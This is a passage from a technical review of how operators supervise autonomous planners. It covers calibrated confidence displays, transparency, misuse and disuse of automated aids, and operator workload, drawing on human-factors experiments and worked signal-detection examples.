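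A recommendation can also be more certain when the forecast is less certain. Suppose the forecast instead gave a range for the crosswind, with the limit still at 20 knots. If the range were 22 to 30 knots, the planner could be confident that Norfield is unsuitable, because the whole range is over the limit. With a narrower range of 19 to 21 knots, it couldn't tell whether the aircraft would be able to land. An operator who judged the planner's confidence by the width of the range would put more trust in the less certain recommendation.

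Displaying uncertainty about the environment shows the operator what to check, which an overall figure such as "60% sure" does not. If the range for the wind is wide, the operator has reason to get a newer report, and the last moment to intervene shows how long they can wait for it.

The range includes only the uncertainty the planner has calculated. If the planner took 22 to 30 knots from the 11:00 forecast, the operator would think a 12-knot crosswind almost impossible, even though Norfield had reported one at 13:50.

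## Showing how confident the autonomy is

Confidence information is a figure or label beside each plan, such as "Divert to Easton: 90% confident", that gives the software's estimate of the chance that the plan is right. A wind forecast of 22 to 30 knots is different because it describes the wind rather than the recommendation. If operators could rely on these confidence estimates, they would know which plans to check and which to accept at once.

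### Where the figure comes from

A planner that uses machine learning often produces a confidence figure as a by-product. A neural network choosing among three airports gives each one a score, and a final step converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100, say 90% for Easton, 7% for Weston and 3% for Norfield. The network's 90% choices might still be right only 70% of the time, because the final step makes the percentages add up to 100 whether or not they are accurate probabilities.

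Another method is to compare the results of several models or several runs of one model. Developers can train twenty networks on different samples of past flights, or run one planner on twenty slightly different forecasts, and count how many results choose Easton. If 18 do, the display can show 90%. But the results can all be wrong for the same reason. Twenty planners that use the 11:00 forecast will probably all choose Easton, even though the wind at Norfield has dropped.

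Developers can also measure how much current conditions differ from those in the software's training data. Sleet with a strong crosswind at a hilltop airport, for example, may be unlike anything in that data. Many plans made in unfamiliar conditions will still be sound, so developers need past results to estimate how often plans are wrong at a given level of difference.

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) proposes a self-assessment that breaks an autonomous system's competence into separate factors. In its experiments, people supervised a simulated delivery robot. Those who saw two of these assessments completed more deliveries on average than the other groups and trusted the robot slightly more. The number of completed deliveries doesn't show how often supervisors overrode a sound plan or let a wrong one proceed.

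### What makes the figure calibrated

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. For example, nine in ten of the plans marked 90% should be sound. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a 90% chance of rain for each of a set of days, when it rains on only 70% of them. Modern neural networks are prone to this kind of overconfidence.

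Developers can often correct miscalibrated confidence after training a model. Nizri and colleagues trained a network to predict rain from about ten years of Australian weather records. On average, its stated probabilities differed from how often it was right by about 9 percentage points. The researchers then used isotonic regression, which adjusts the stated probabilities to fit past results while keeping them in the same order. This reduced the gap to less than 1 point, while the network's accuracy hardly changed (79.5% before, 79.7% after).

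To be useful, a confidence figure has to be higher for sound plans than for wrong ones, as well as calibrated. An aid that is right 75% of the time and shows "75%" beside every plan is perfectly calibrated, but an operator can't use the figure to tell which plans are more likely to be right.

Very high confidence figures are hard to verify. If a developer checks 100 past plans marked 99.9%, the most likely number of errors is zero, whether the true success rate is 99.9% or 99.5%. Even 3,000 such plans without an error would only just support the claim that fewer than one in a thousand is wrong.

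People may also misread an accurate figure. Nizri and colleagues gave 150 people a forecast from one of five versions of a forecasting system and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibrating the probabilities was not enough to align people's decisions with them. Decisions followed the predictions more closely when the researchers also corrected for people's tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than they are, for example by showing an 80% chance as about 90%. Trust ratings did not differ.

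Exaggerating the displayed confidence would be hard to justify on an aircraft. The study measured agreement with the model, which isn't the same as making good decisions, and a displayed 90% would no longer mean that the autonomy is right nine times in ten. Regular users might also learn to discount the exaggeration.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) found that, under favourable conditions, people can quickly learn how to interpret an AI's stated confidence. In their study, 200 people judged whether an AI had correctly said which of two colours was more common among moving dots. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. With an overconfident AI, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten of 50 trials to 87% in the last ten. They did about as well with an underconfident AI. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably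 wrong, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern.

However, the participants got feedback after every trial, and the AI was wrong half the time, so they saw about 25 errors. An operator whose autonomy is wrong once in a thousand plans would need about 25,000 plans to see as many, and might not find out about every error.

### An icing aid for pilots

The best-known evidence for showing confidence comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, with a neural network helping them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence.

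The pilots who saw the aid's current confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. These results are stronger evidence than a trust rating because the display improved both the pilots' knowledge of the aid and the safety of the flight.

Tatasciore and colleagues note that many of the pilots reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right. In their study, the advice was right 89% of the time when the aid's confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. A pilot who rejected 100 pieces of low-confidence advice would therefore have rejected 75 wrong ones and 25 right ones. That is a reasonable policy when ice is building up and there is little time to check.

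Rejecting all low-confidence advice makes sense only if that advice is wrong more often than right. If it were right 60% of the time, an operator would reject 60 good recommendations for every 40 bad ones. The operator therefore needs to know what "low" means as a number, because the word suggests that the advice is probably wrong.

### Accurate labels in the vehicle selection task

Tatasciore and colleagues tested labels of this second kind. Of their 131 students, 67 saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate.

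Showing the labels made no overall difference to accuracy. The hit rate was .88 without them and .89 with them, the correct rejection rate was .73 and .72, and d′ was 1.99 and 1.98. The labels did not significantly change decision times, workload or trust either.

The students hadn't ignored the labels, though. Among those who saw them, decisions differed clearly between the two kinds of mission.

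| | "Somewhat" confident | "Highly" confident |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans per 100 missions | 30 | 45 |
| Wrong plans per 100 missions | 20 | 5 |
| Hit rate | .87 | .91 |
| Correct rejection rate | .74 | .64 |
| d′ | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| c | −.23 | −.53 |
| Time for a correct choice | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

When the aid's label showed high confidence, students accepted more of its plans, both sound and wrong. The label made them more willing to agree, but their ability to tell sound plans from wrong ones, measured by d′, did not differ significantly.

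It is sensible for operators to change how readily they accept plans in response to an accurate label. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the best cut-off (c) is about −0.22 when 60% of plans are sound and −1.22 when 90% are. The students' cut-off was almost exactly right on the "somewhat confident" missions but much too cautious on the "highly confident" ones, where they chose the right vehicle about 88% of the time, slightly less often than if they had accepted every plan. However, each student saw only ten wrong plans labelled "highly confident", so the correct rejection rate of .64 is imprecise.

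The labels may have had no overall benefit partly because both favoured acceptance. A student with no other information should accept a plan whether it is 60% or 90% likely to be right, so the label matters only when the student already has some doubt about the plan. In the icing experiment, low confidence made rejection the better choice, so even a pilot with no other information could benefit from knowing the confidence level.

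The researchers had also hoped that lower confidence would prompt students to examine the aid's reasoning, and that the high-transparency display would then help them find the mistake. Students took longer over the lower-confidence plans, but the labels worked no better with that display. The researchers had assigned the labels to missions at random, in fixed proportions, so students could not tell from "somewhat confident" whether to look for a missing storm or a miscalculated one. Students still accepted about five of the 20 wrong plans with this label.

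Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, also found that people reported targets more readily when an automated aid was more confident. They showed 41 students radar images for one second each, followed by the aid's confidence that the image contained a target. The confidence figures were accurate, so three-quarters of the images marked 75% contained one. When a clear image contained no target, students still reported one 26% of the time if the aid was 25% confident, 40% if it was 50% confident and 63% if it was 75% confident. Without the aid, they did so 36% of the time.

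The aid's description also affected the students' responses. Some read that it was an advanced system with superior test scores, and others that it was obsolete. When images were poor and the aid displayed 50% confidence, the first group reported absent targets 68% of the time and the second 58%. Testing a confidence display under a flattering product name may therefore give different results from testing it under a plain one.

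In other experiments, alarms with several levels, such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high", helped people more than alarms with only two. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that people in those experiments were also doing a second task. With less time to check, they may have depended more on the alarm's level. The students choosing vehicles had no second task, so their result may not apply to an operator with several aircraft.

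### Explanations and ratings on a ship

Pharmer and colleagues studied two ways of helping students use the ship collision aid. In their first experiment, they explained beforehand which factors the aid used, and in the second they showed its confidence during the task.

The first experiment built on an earlier one in which an aid often recommended turning left to pass in front of another ship, against the usual rule of turning right to pass behind, and students often refused. The researchers added the collision rules to the aid's calculations and told 72 new students that it now accounted for the rules as well as safety and efficiency. Compliance with turn recommendations rose from 66% to 72%, closer to the aid's reliability of 87.5%, and compliance with left-turn recommendations rose from 48% to 61%. Compliance with wrong advice fell from 85% to 68%, which suggests that the students hadn't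 simply become more obedient.

This is encouraging, but the experiment had no group that used the new aid without the explanation. An aid that takes into account the rules against left turns will recommend one only when the other advantages are large enough, so the remaining left turns may have been easier to accept even without the explanation. The paper also gives compliance in the earlier experiment as 71% in one passage and 66% in another. Its results for the first experiment report safer manoeuvres, but its general discussion reports no improvement.

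The second experiment was a better test because it compared two groups directly. Half of the 56 students saw the aid's confidence as a percentage. This aid made more errors than the first, and its turn advice was right 75% of the time. It made mistakes more often when left and right turns were about equally safe, and its confidence was lower in those cases.

| Choice between left and right | Confidence shown | Advice right | Compliance, both groups |
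|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |

The ratings brought no benefit. Students with ratings followed 76% of the correct advice, compared with 75% for those without. They followed 61% of the wrong advice, compared with 51%, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Trust and safety didn't differ significantly either.

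These ratings were poorly calibrated, as the table shows. The aid's accuracy varied by 41 percentage points, but its stated confidence varied by only about 15. A student who saw 67% on one problem and 77% on another would have little reason to treat them differently, although the aid was wrong on about four in ten hard problems and no easy ones. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence against well-calibrated ratings.

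The ratings may also have repeated what students could already see. With both groups combined, students followed the aid less on harder problems, and Pharmer and colleagues think the students had learned from feedback that the aid made more mistakes on those. A confidence figure is more useful when it reflects something the operator can't see, such as disagreement among forecasts.

### When one plan in a thousand is wrong

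In these experiments, the aids were wrong often enough for low confidence to be a serious sign of trouble. Autonomy in service may be wrong much less often, and a warning would then be less likely to indicate a real error, even if the warning system is good. Suppose the autonomy makes 10,000 plans, of which 10 are wrong, and a low-confidence warning appears on 9 of the wrong plans and 5% of the sound ones.

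| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound plans | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| All plans | about 509 | about 9,491 | 10,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the warnings are real, so a plan with a warning still has a 98% chance of being sound.

An operator who rejected every plan with a warning, as many of McGuirl and Sarter's pilots did, would avoid 9 wrong plans but lose about 500 sound ones, or about 55 for every wrong plan avoided. If the operator can't check the plans, rejecting every plan with a warning is worthwhile only when accepting a wrong plan is more than 55 times as harmful as rejecting a sound one.

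Operators could also learn to ignore the warnings, as pilots do when false alarms are frequent. If real warnings occur at random, an operator's first 50 warnings have about a 40% chance of all being false.

Operators can make better use of the warnings by checking the plans they flag. At two minutes each, checking all 10,000 plans would take about 333 hours. Checking only the 509 with warnings would take about 17 hours and still cover nine of the ten wrong plans. If operators did as well as Tatasciore and colleagues' students did on "somewhat confident" missions, they would catch about 7 of those 9 wrong plans but also reject about 65 sound ones. They might well do worse, because the students knew that 40% of the plans on those missions were wrong, while these operators would find a mistake only once in about 57 checks.

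The wording of the warning matters for the same reason. A calibrated percentage would be about 98.2% for a plan with a warning and 99.99% for one without, and most operators would probably treat both as near certainties. The difference is clearer as a chance of error, about 1 in 57 compared with 1 in 9,500. "Low confidence" overstates the risk, because it suggests that the plan is probably wrong. "Check before accepting" would fit these error rates better.

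### Making the warning useful

The simplest way to reduce false warnings is to raise the software's warning threshold, but the software will then miss more wrong plans. The table below estimates the trade-off for the same detector, assuming the standard bell curves of signal detection theory.

| Sound plans marked | False warnings | Wrong plans caught, out of 10 | Warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
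| 5% | about 500 | 9 | 2% |
| 1% | about 100 | about 7 | 7% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 4 | 30% |

At the strictest setting, an operator would see only about 14 warnings in 10,000 plans and would have good reason to take each one seriously, but more than half of the wrong plans would come without a warning. The right setting depends on how harmful a wrong plan is and how much time the operator has for checks.

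A second test can remove most false warnings while keeping most real ones. Suppose the software runs another check on every plan that would get a warning, and this check also catches 90% of wrong plans and flags 5% of sound ones. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, about 33 warnings remain, of which 8 are real. For the diversion, the second test could compare the forecast with the latest airport report. Another model using the 11:00 forecast would help much less, because it would tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

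A warning is also more useful if it includes its cause, such as the newer report from Norfield, so that the operator doesn't have to search the whole plan. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) offers some support for this from a different task, answering questions with help from AI. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, but explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

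Confidence displays don't help when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong plan. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that confidence information causes problems when the automation has missed something or has no access to it. If the planner never received Norfield's 13:50 report, it could show 99% confidence in the diversion, and an operator who had learned to check only plans with low confidence would accept it.

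## Wrong plans accepted and sound plans rejected as reliability rises

Even without a confidence display, operators can stop checking plans and accept wrong ones because the autonomy has been right for so long. Operators who have seen many wrong plans instead start to reject sound ones. A transparency display could in principle reduce both errors, because it lets operators judge each plan by its contents rather than by the autonomy's record. In most experiments that have tested this, the display has reduced only the rejection of sound plans.

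### An aid that is accurate 65% or 90% of the time

Gegoff and colleagues varied both reliability and transparency in their 2023 experiment with the vehicle selection task. They divided 193 people, mostly students, into four groups, and each group completed 120 missions with one of two aids and one of two displays. One aid gave accurate information on 65% of missions and the other on 90%. The researchers withheld these figures, describing one aid as "only reasonably reliable" and the other as highly reliable but imperfect. Participants learned how accurate their aid was from feedback after every mission. The medium-transparency display showed the aid's final scores, and the high-transparency display also showed how the aid had calculated them.

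With the medium-transparency display, the hit rate was much lower for the less reliable aid than for the more reliable one, at roughly .83 compared with .93 (estimated from the paper's averages and effect size). With the high-transparency display, the hit rate did not differ significantly between the two aids. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency protected people against the extra disuse that an unreliable aid causes.

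The high-transparency display did not similarly protect against misuse. Participants using it rejected 76% of the less reliable aid's wrong plans but only 65% of the more reliable aid's. With the medium display, participants rejected 67% of the more reliable aid's wrong plans, so the extra information made almost no difference for that aid.

The result for disuse is statistically strong but harder to interpret, because a hit in this study also required the operator to judge the aid's information correctly. The less reliable aid more often gave inaccurate information with a sound plan, and these inaccuracies are easy to overlook on the medium display. In some of the trials not counted as hits, operators may therefore have missed an inaccuracy rather than rejected a sound plan.

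The researchers partly answered this concern by repeating the analysis on 90 missions that were identical for both aids, including in whether the aid's information was accurate. The effects were the same or stronger, so the different mix of missions cannot explain the result. However, people who expect an aid to be unreliable may also suspect accurate information while still accepting the plan, which would lower their hit rate without any disuse.

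The result for misuse is statistically weaker. Across all four groups, neither transparency, reliability, nor their interaction (p = .12) had a significant effect on the correct rejection rate. The fall from .76 to .65 comes from a comparison planned in advance. The reported p = .02 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .04. The more reliable aid also gave inaccurate information on only 12 missions, and on some of those it still recommended the right vehicle, so each participant's correct rejection rate is based on very few wrong plans.

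People can misuse a more reliable aid at a higher rate and still accept fewer wrong plans in total. With the fuller display, participants accepted 24% of wrong plans from the less reliable aid and 35% from the more reliable one. But the less reliable aid made mistakes on 42 missions and the more reliable one on only 12. If the same share of those mistakes led to a wrong plan, people with the more reliable aid accepted fewer than half as many wrong plans, so that aid was still safer overall.

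### Six experiments pooled

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled six of their experiments comparing low- and high-transparency displays in the vehicle selection task. Four were earlier experiments, and two were new ones that mainly tested whether people benefit from choosing the transparency level themselves. The analysis gave more weight to more precise results and allowed the true effect to differ between experiments.

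On average, high transparency increased the hit rate and sensitivity (d′) and made participants more inclined to agree with the aid, but it did not significantly change the correct rejection rate. Participants also decided faster, reported less workload, trusted the aid more and found it easier to use. The worked example from the group's 2024 experiment had the same pattern.

Including the two new experiments makes this average more credible, because neither found a significant overall improvement in sensitivity, and a review of only the successful experiments would have given a more favorable estimate. In the first, 73 students used an aid that was right 80% of the time. The fuller display raised the hit rate from .88 to .92, so students rejected about three fewer sound plans per 100 missions. Response bias (c) moved from −.30 to −.48, further toward accepting plans. The correct rejection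 rate was lowest with the fuller display, but did not differ significantly between displays. In the second experiment, with 88 students, the hit rate rose again and the correct rejection rate did not change significantly.

Pooling the experiments makes it less likely that the result is due to chance, but it can't correct for features they share. All six used the same kind of task, in which rejecting a plan is unusually easy, and the two new ones tested students.

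### Results from other experiments

*Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues, 2021) reports another experiment with uncrewed vehicles, which had a worse outcome. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, increased transparency made people more inclined to agree with the automation, lowered their correct rejection rate and reduced their sensitivity. This experiment can't be one of the four earlier ones in the pooled analysis, because sensitivity rose in all of those.

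Reduced sensitivity is a more serious problem than a greater readiness to agree. Suppose a new display raises the hit rate from .85 to .87 but lowers the correct rejection rate from .75 to .60. Sensitivity then falls from about 1.7 to 1.4, which means operators have become worse at telling sound plans from wrong ones. With the old display, operators who were slightly readier to accept plans could have reached the same hit rate of .87 and still rejected about 72% of the wrong ones.

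Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people do not always process the extra information well enough to verify the advice. A detailed explanation may reassure someone who only glances at it, because detailed explanations of wrong and sound plans look much alike. This could be why the same kind of information helps in one experiment and harms in another, but confirming it would require evidence about what people read.

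Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) also varied both reliability and transparency in *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*. Their 32 participants worked with a simulated swarm, a large group of robots that coordinate with one another. According to Gegoff and colleagues, the swarm's reliability was 70% or 90%, and participants worked with or without transparency. Higher reliability led people to accept more advice, both correct and wrong, and to accept more of it without verifying it. Transparency made their use of the automation more accurate, and this effect did not depend significantly on reliability.

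This result is more hopeful than the one from the vehicle task, because the benefit of transparency didn't clearly disappear at 90% reliability. But an experiment with 32 people could easily miss a moderate difference between its effects at 70% and 90%. Hussein and colleagues recommend transparency "especially when swarm reliability is high", but their results are better evidence for using it at both levels than for a greater benefit at 90%.

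Hussein and colleagues also distinguish trust that comes from reliability from trust that comes from transparency. Both were associated with high reliance and shorter response times, but correct rejections were less frequent with reliability-based trust and more frequent with transparency-based trust. An operator who trusts a swarm because its displays make sense may therefore behave differently from one who trusts it because it has always worked, even if both give the same trust rating.

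The correlations don't show that the two kinds of trust caused the difference. Higher reliability increased both trust and misuse, and transparency increased both trust and accuracy, so the same correlations could appear even if trust had no effect on whether people rejected wrong advice.

Gegoff and colleagues found only one other earlier experiment that varied both reliability and transparency. Participants monitored a simulated squad of soldiers with a robot that was 67% or 100% reliable. The only effect was that they trusted the more reliable robot more. The experiment could not show how misuse changes as reliability rises, because a robot that is always right gives people no wrong advice to accept.

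### When a check is worth the effort

Gegoff and colleagues explain the misuse they found with theories of how supervisors divide their attention. According to these theories, people look at information when they expect it to be worth the effort. They have less reason to study an aid's graphs when the aid has nearly always been right, and adding detail to the graphs doesn't help if they don't read them. Some theorists consider it sensible to check a reliable aid less, because the operator can use the time for something else.

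A simple version of the argument compares the expected benefit of a check with its cost. A check is worthwhile if:

P(wrong) × P(detected) × loss > cost

P(wrong) is the chance that the plan is wrong, and P(detected) is the chance that a check reveals the error if there is one. The loss is the harm from accepting a wrong plan, and the cost is the effort of one check, in the same units. The table shows how large the loss must be for a check to be worthwhile, assuming that a check takes 1 unit of effort and reveals 70% of errors.

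| Wrong plans | Loss must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | about 6 units |
| 1 in 10 | about 14 units |
| 1 in 100 | about 143 units |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,430 units |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 14,300 units |

If a unit is one minute of the operator's time, a check in the first row is worthwhile when a wrong plan would waste more than six minutes. In the last row, a check is worthwhile only if a wrong plan would do harm equivalent to losing more than about 240 hours.

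Many accidents would cost far more than that. If a minute of an operator's time costs $1 and a wrong plan would destroy a $100,000 aircraft, a check at the lowest error rate saves $7 on average, so the aircraft's owner would want the operator to check every plan. But the operator makes the effort every time and very rarely sees a benefit. At 40 plans a day, an operator who checked them all would catch one wrong plan about every 357 working days. An operator who has never seen an error may also underestimate the chance of one.

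A transparency display can make checking take less effort or catch more errors, but a large rise in reliability can easily outweigh both improvements. In the 2023 experiment, the more reliable aid made mistakes 3.5 times less often than the other. If wrong plans became rarer in the same proportion, a wrong plan had to cause 3.5 times as much loss to justify a check. The fuller display cut the time for a correct decision by a quarter, from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. Even if it cut the effort of checking by the same proportion, the loss would still have to be about 2.6 times as large as with the less reliable aid. When one plan in 10,000 is wrong, a display that made detection certain would reduce the required loss only from 14,300 units to 10,000.

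The simple formula also leaves out the possibility that an operator who checks a sound plan may wrongly reject it. Suppose this happens in 9% of checks on sound plans, and each wrongful rejection carries a penalty of 10 units. The average penalty per check then rises from 1 unit to about 1.9, and the required loss at the lowest error rate rises to about 27,000. A display can make checks more worthwhile by flagging the most doubtful plans, although most of these warnings will be false when errors are rare.

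### Do people check more when the stakes are higher?

If people weigh the benefits of a check against its drawbacks, they should check more when a mistake would have worse consequences. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, using payments to make some decisions riskier than others. Participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with help from an imperfect aid. They could verify its advice with a calculator, but they incurred a penalty for doing so.

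On high-risk missions, participants verified the advice more often, rejected more of the wrong advice, and reported a higher workload. This fits the expected-value account well, because people accepted the extra work of checking when the possible loss was larger.

Transparency reduced verification but did not make decisions more accurate. It also removed the extra time that participants otherwise spent on high-risk decisions. Loft and colleagues count both changes as benefits. That is reasonable if the display gave people the same assurance for less effort, but people who read the aid's account instead of doing a separate calculation may become more dependent on it. NASA's pilots also looked at independent sources less often when their planner showed its estimated chance of landing. Neither experiment shows whether people would return to independent checks if the display were misleading.

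The first of the two new experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues did not reproduce the earlier effect of risk. It used the same method, with a larger loss of bonus for mistakes on high-risk missions. Risk made no significant difference to hits, correct rejections, sensitivity, bias or decision time. The researchers can't rule out that students saw little risk in either kind of mission, but they think this unlikely because they had explained the penalties.

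The penalty for checking may explain the different results. Loft and colleagues' participants had to decide whether each check was worth the penalty, so higher stakes could change their decision. The later experiment had no penalty for looking at the information, so students may have looked at about as much of it whatever the stakes. This is only a possible explanation, and the evidence that higher stakes improve checking is mixed.

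The evidence about reliability is also mixed. People accepted more advice without verifying it when the swarm was more reliable, as the theory predicts. In the 2023 vehicle experiment, correct decisions took 14.3 seconds on average with the more reliable aid and 17.2 seconds with the less reliable one. But workload did not differ significantly between the aids, although less checking should have reduced it. With the medium display, correct rejections did not differ significantly either. The theory doesn't explain why reliability should affect checking with one display and not the other.

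### Operators who look and still accept a wrong plan

People may instead look at the information and fail to understand it. Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether people misunderstood it or didn't look. A clearer graph could help people who misread the current one but would do little for people who ignore it.

If misunderstanding were the whole problem, participants should have done about equally badly with both aids, because the graphs worked the same way. Correct rejections instead fell from 76% to 65%, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation because the comparison is uncertain.

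The group's 2025 experiment gives better evidence that people can understand the displays. When Gegoff and colleagues asked students whether the information was accurate, they answered correctly on 93% of missions with a recommendation. Always answering "accurate" would have scored only about 65%, because the information was inaccurate on roughly a third of the missions. Even if every wrong answer was a missed inaccuracy, students would have missed only about a fifth of the inaccurate information. However, the question itself gave them a reason to check the information.

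An operator can also notice a mistake but misjudge its consequences. Some of the aid's mistakes are harmless, so a student who sees that the aid missed a storm has to work out whether the storm changes the answer. This requires combining the corrected score with the weights, which the graph does not do.

The responses from the 2023 experiment could help separate these explanations. Participants chose between "Info Accurate Plan A", "Info Inaccurate Plan A" and "Info Inaccurate Plan B". When Plan A was wrong, participants who chose "Info Accurate Plan A" had missed the mistake or not looked for it, while those who chose "Info Inaccurate Plan A" had apparently noticed a mistake but still thought the plan was right. If most misuse came from the second group, a display that recalculated the result after a correction would help more than a reminder to check.

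Misuse can also rise even when operators look as carefully and understand as much as before. When wrong plans are rarer, an operator should require stronger evidence before rejecting one. The table shows the best possible performance for an operator with a sensitivity of 1.95, the value from the worked example with the fuller display, if both kinds of error are equally harmful.

| Wrong plans | Best c | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate |
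|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | −0.32 | .90 | .74 |
| 10% | −1.13 | .98 | .44 |

An ideal operator would therefore catch a much smaller share of wrong plans from the more reliable aid without checking any less. The observed correct rejection rate fell from .76 to .65, a smaller drop than the ideal operator's. A lower rate is thus poor evidence by itself that people have stopped reading the display. However, where accepting a wrong plan does much more harm than rejecting a sound one, operators should not become as willing to accept the more reliable aid's plans as this ideal operator would.

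Gegoff and colleagues recommend recording eye movements, or covering the information so that participants must uncover the parts they want to see. Either method would show whether participants looked at the part of the graph that contained the mistake. Researchers would still need to ask them what they understood, because a person can look directly at the place where a symbol is missing without noticing that it should be there.

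### From one mistake in ten to one in 10,000

The more reliable aid in the 2023 vehicle experiment still made a mistake on one mission in ten. An autonomous planner in service might make one wrong plan in 10,000, and the experiment's two levels of reliability are far too few to predict how operators would respond to such a planner.

Two simple projections from the 2023 results show how large the uncertainty is. With the fuller display, the correct rejection rate fell by 11 percentage points as reliability rose from 65% to 90%. If it kept falling in a straight line, operators would reject about 61% of wrong plans at 99.99% reliability. If it instead fell by the same amount with each tenfold drop in the error rate, they would reject only about 4%. Nothing in the experiment favors either projection, and both assume that every mistake by the aid is a wrong plan.

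The experiments mainly show what operators can do when frequent system mistakes and regular feedback encourage them to check plans. Without that encouragement, their correct rejection rate in routine work could be well below the 65–76% in the 2023 experiment.

Professional operators may, however, catch more wrong plans than students do, because they have more training and their organisations can require checks. They also have more reason to check, since a mistake could destroy an aircraft or kill someone instead of losing them a small bonus. But errors are still just as rare in the plans they check, and a required check can become a formality after thousands of sound plans.

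A more reliable planner may also make different kinds of errors. Gegoff and colleagues' two aids made the same kinds of mistakes, and the more reliable aid made them less often. Developers who improve a real planner will probably remove the obvious errors first. The remaining errors may depend on unusual weather or missing data, so they may be harder for an operator to recognise as well as rarer.

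As wrong plans become rarer, even careful operators would need to be much better at telling them from sound ones. If operators checked every plan with a sensitivity of 1.95 and caught 70% of the wrong ones, they would also reject about 7.7% of the sound ones. With an aid that is right 75% of the time, they would reject about 6 sound plans for every 17 or 18 wrong ones. With one wrong plan in 10,000, they would reject about 1,100 sound plans for each wrong one they caught. They would need a sensitivity of about 4.3 to catch the same share of wrong plans while rejecting only one sound plan for each.

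So the laboratory results don't reliably predict how often operators would catch very rare errors. They may apply more directly to conditions in which an otherwise reliable planner often fails. Suppose one flight in 1,000 meets sleet at a hilltop airport, and the planner is wrong on one in ten of those flights but never on any other. Its overall error rate is one in 10,000. If an operator knows only this average, a check is justified only when the possible loss is at least about 14,300 units, but that threshold falls to about 14 when the operator recognises the dangerous conditions.

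## Attention, workload and time taken by the display

Operators who read a transparency display for every plan spend most of that effort on plans with nothing wrong in them. Suppose the operator in the coastal search takes 15 seconds to read the explanation of the autonomy's plan to send the northern aircraft around a bank of cloud. At 25 metres a second, each of the other two aircraft flies 375 metres unwatched in that time.

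A display can have four separate costs, and an experiment that measures one may miss the others.

| Cost | Usual measure | Weakness of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Seconds until the operator responds | A faster response may mean less checking |
| Felt workload | Ratings during or after a session | People can't report what they failed to notice |
| Attention taken from other aircraft or tasks | Performance on a second task, or eye tracking | Looking at something doesn't guarantee understanding it |
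| Clutter that hides an alert | Share of alerts missed, and time to notice the rest | Needs many alerts for a reliable figure |

The most common workload rating is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly they think they performed. In the full version, they also see each of the 15 possible pairs and choose which of the two contributed more to their workload. Each rating's weight is the number of times that item was chosen, from 0 to 5, so the weights add up to 15.

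Suppose an operator gives ratings of 80, 10, 60, 70, 30 and 40, in that order, with weights of 5, 0, 4, 3, 1 and 2. The weighted score is 960 ÷ 15 = 64, but the plain average of the six ratings is about 48. Some researchers use the weighted score and others the average, so a designer shouldn't compare scores from different experiments, but can compare two displays within one experiment.

The questionnaire also interrupts the work, so researchers usually give it at the end of a session. To follow workload as it changes, they can ask for a single quick rating every 30 seconds or after each decision.

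### Seventeen experiments on workload

The main evidence that transparency adds little mental workload comes from a review by van de Merwe and colleagues. They searched three databases for work published between 2000 and January 2021, found 1,575 different articles, and kept 17 experiments from safety-critical fields. Two of these experiments found that transparency increased mental workload. The others that reported workload found no change or a decrease.

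The results differed with the operator's role. In six experiments people responded to the software's proposals, as the operator does in the coastal search. None found a change in workload. Three found that people accepted more of the sound proposals and rejected more of the wrong ones. One experiment found slower responses, two found faster ones and another found no difference.

When people supervised the software and could step in, transparency tended to improve performance and situation awareness, and workload usually fell or stayed the same. The effects were unclear when people only monitored the software.

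Nine of the 17 experiments measured situation awareness. Some found an improvement and others found no effect, which may be partly because they measured it differently. In one method, experimenters freeze the simulation and ask participants questions with known answers. In another, participants rate their own awareness. An experiment that used both methods found an improvement only when participants were asked questions with known answers. The reviewers suggest that self-ratings may reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

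The review is encouraging, but it counts results rather than pooling them, because many of the papers reported too few statistics. Some experiments had as few as 10 participants, too few to rule out a real increase in workload. Twelve of the 17 also used people without professional experience of the task.

### Reading text and reading graphics

One of the two increases in workload came from an experiment in which people supervised a simple robot that described its actions in text. When the robot reported that it had seen an obstacle and was turning, the fuller messages added a purpose that most people could have guessed, such as "in order to avoid a collision". Situation awareness and performance did not improve, but NASA-TLX scores rose, mainly because participants rated physical demand higher. The researchers thought participants had experienced the extra reading as physical effort.

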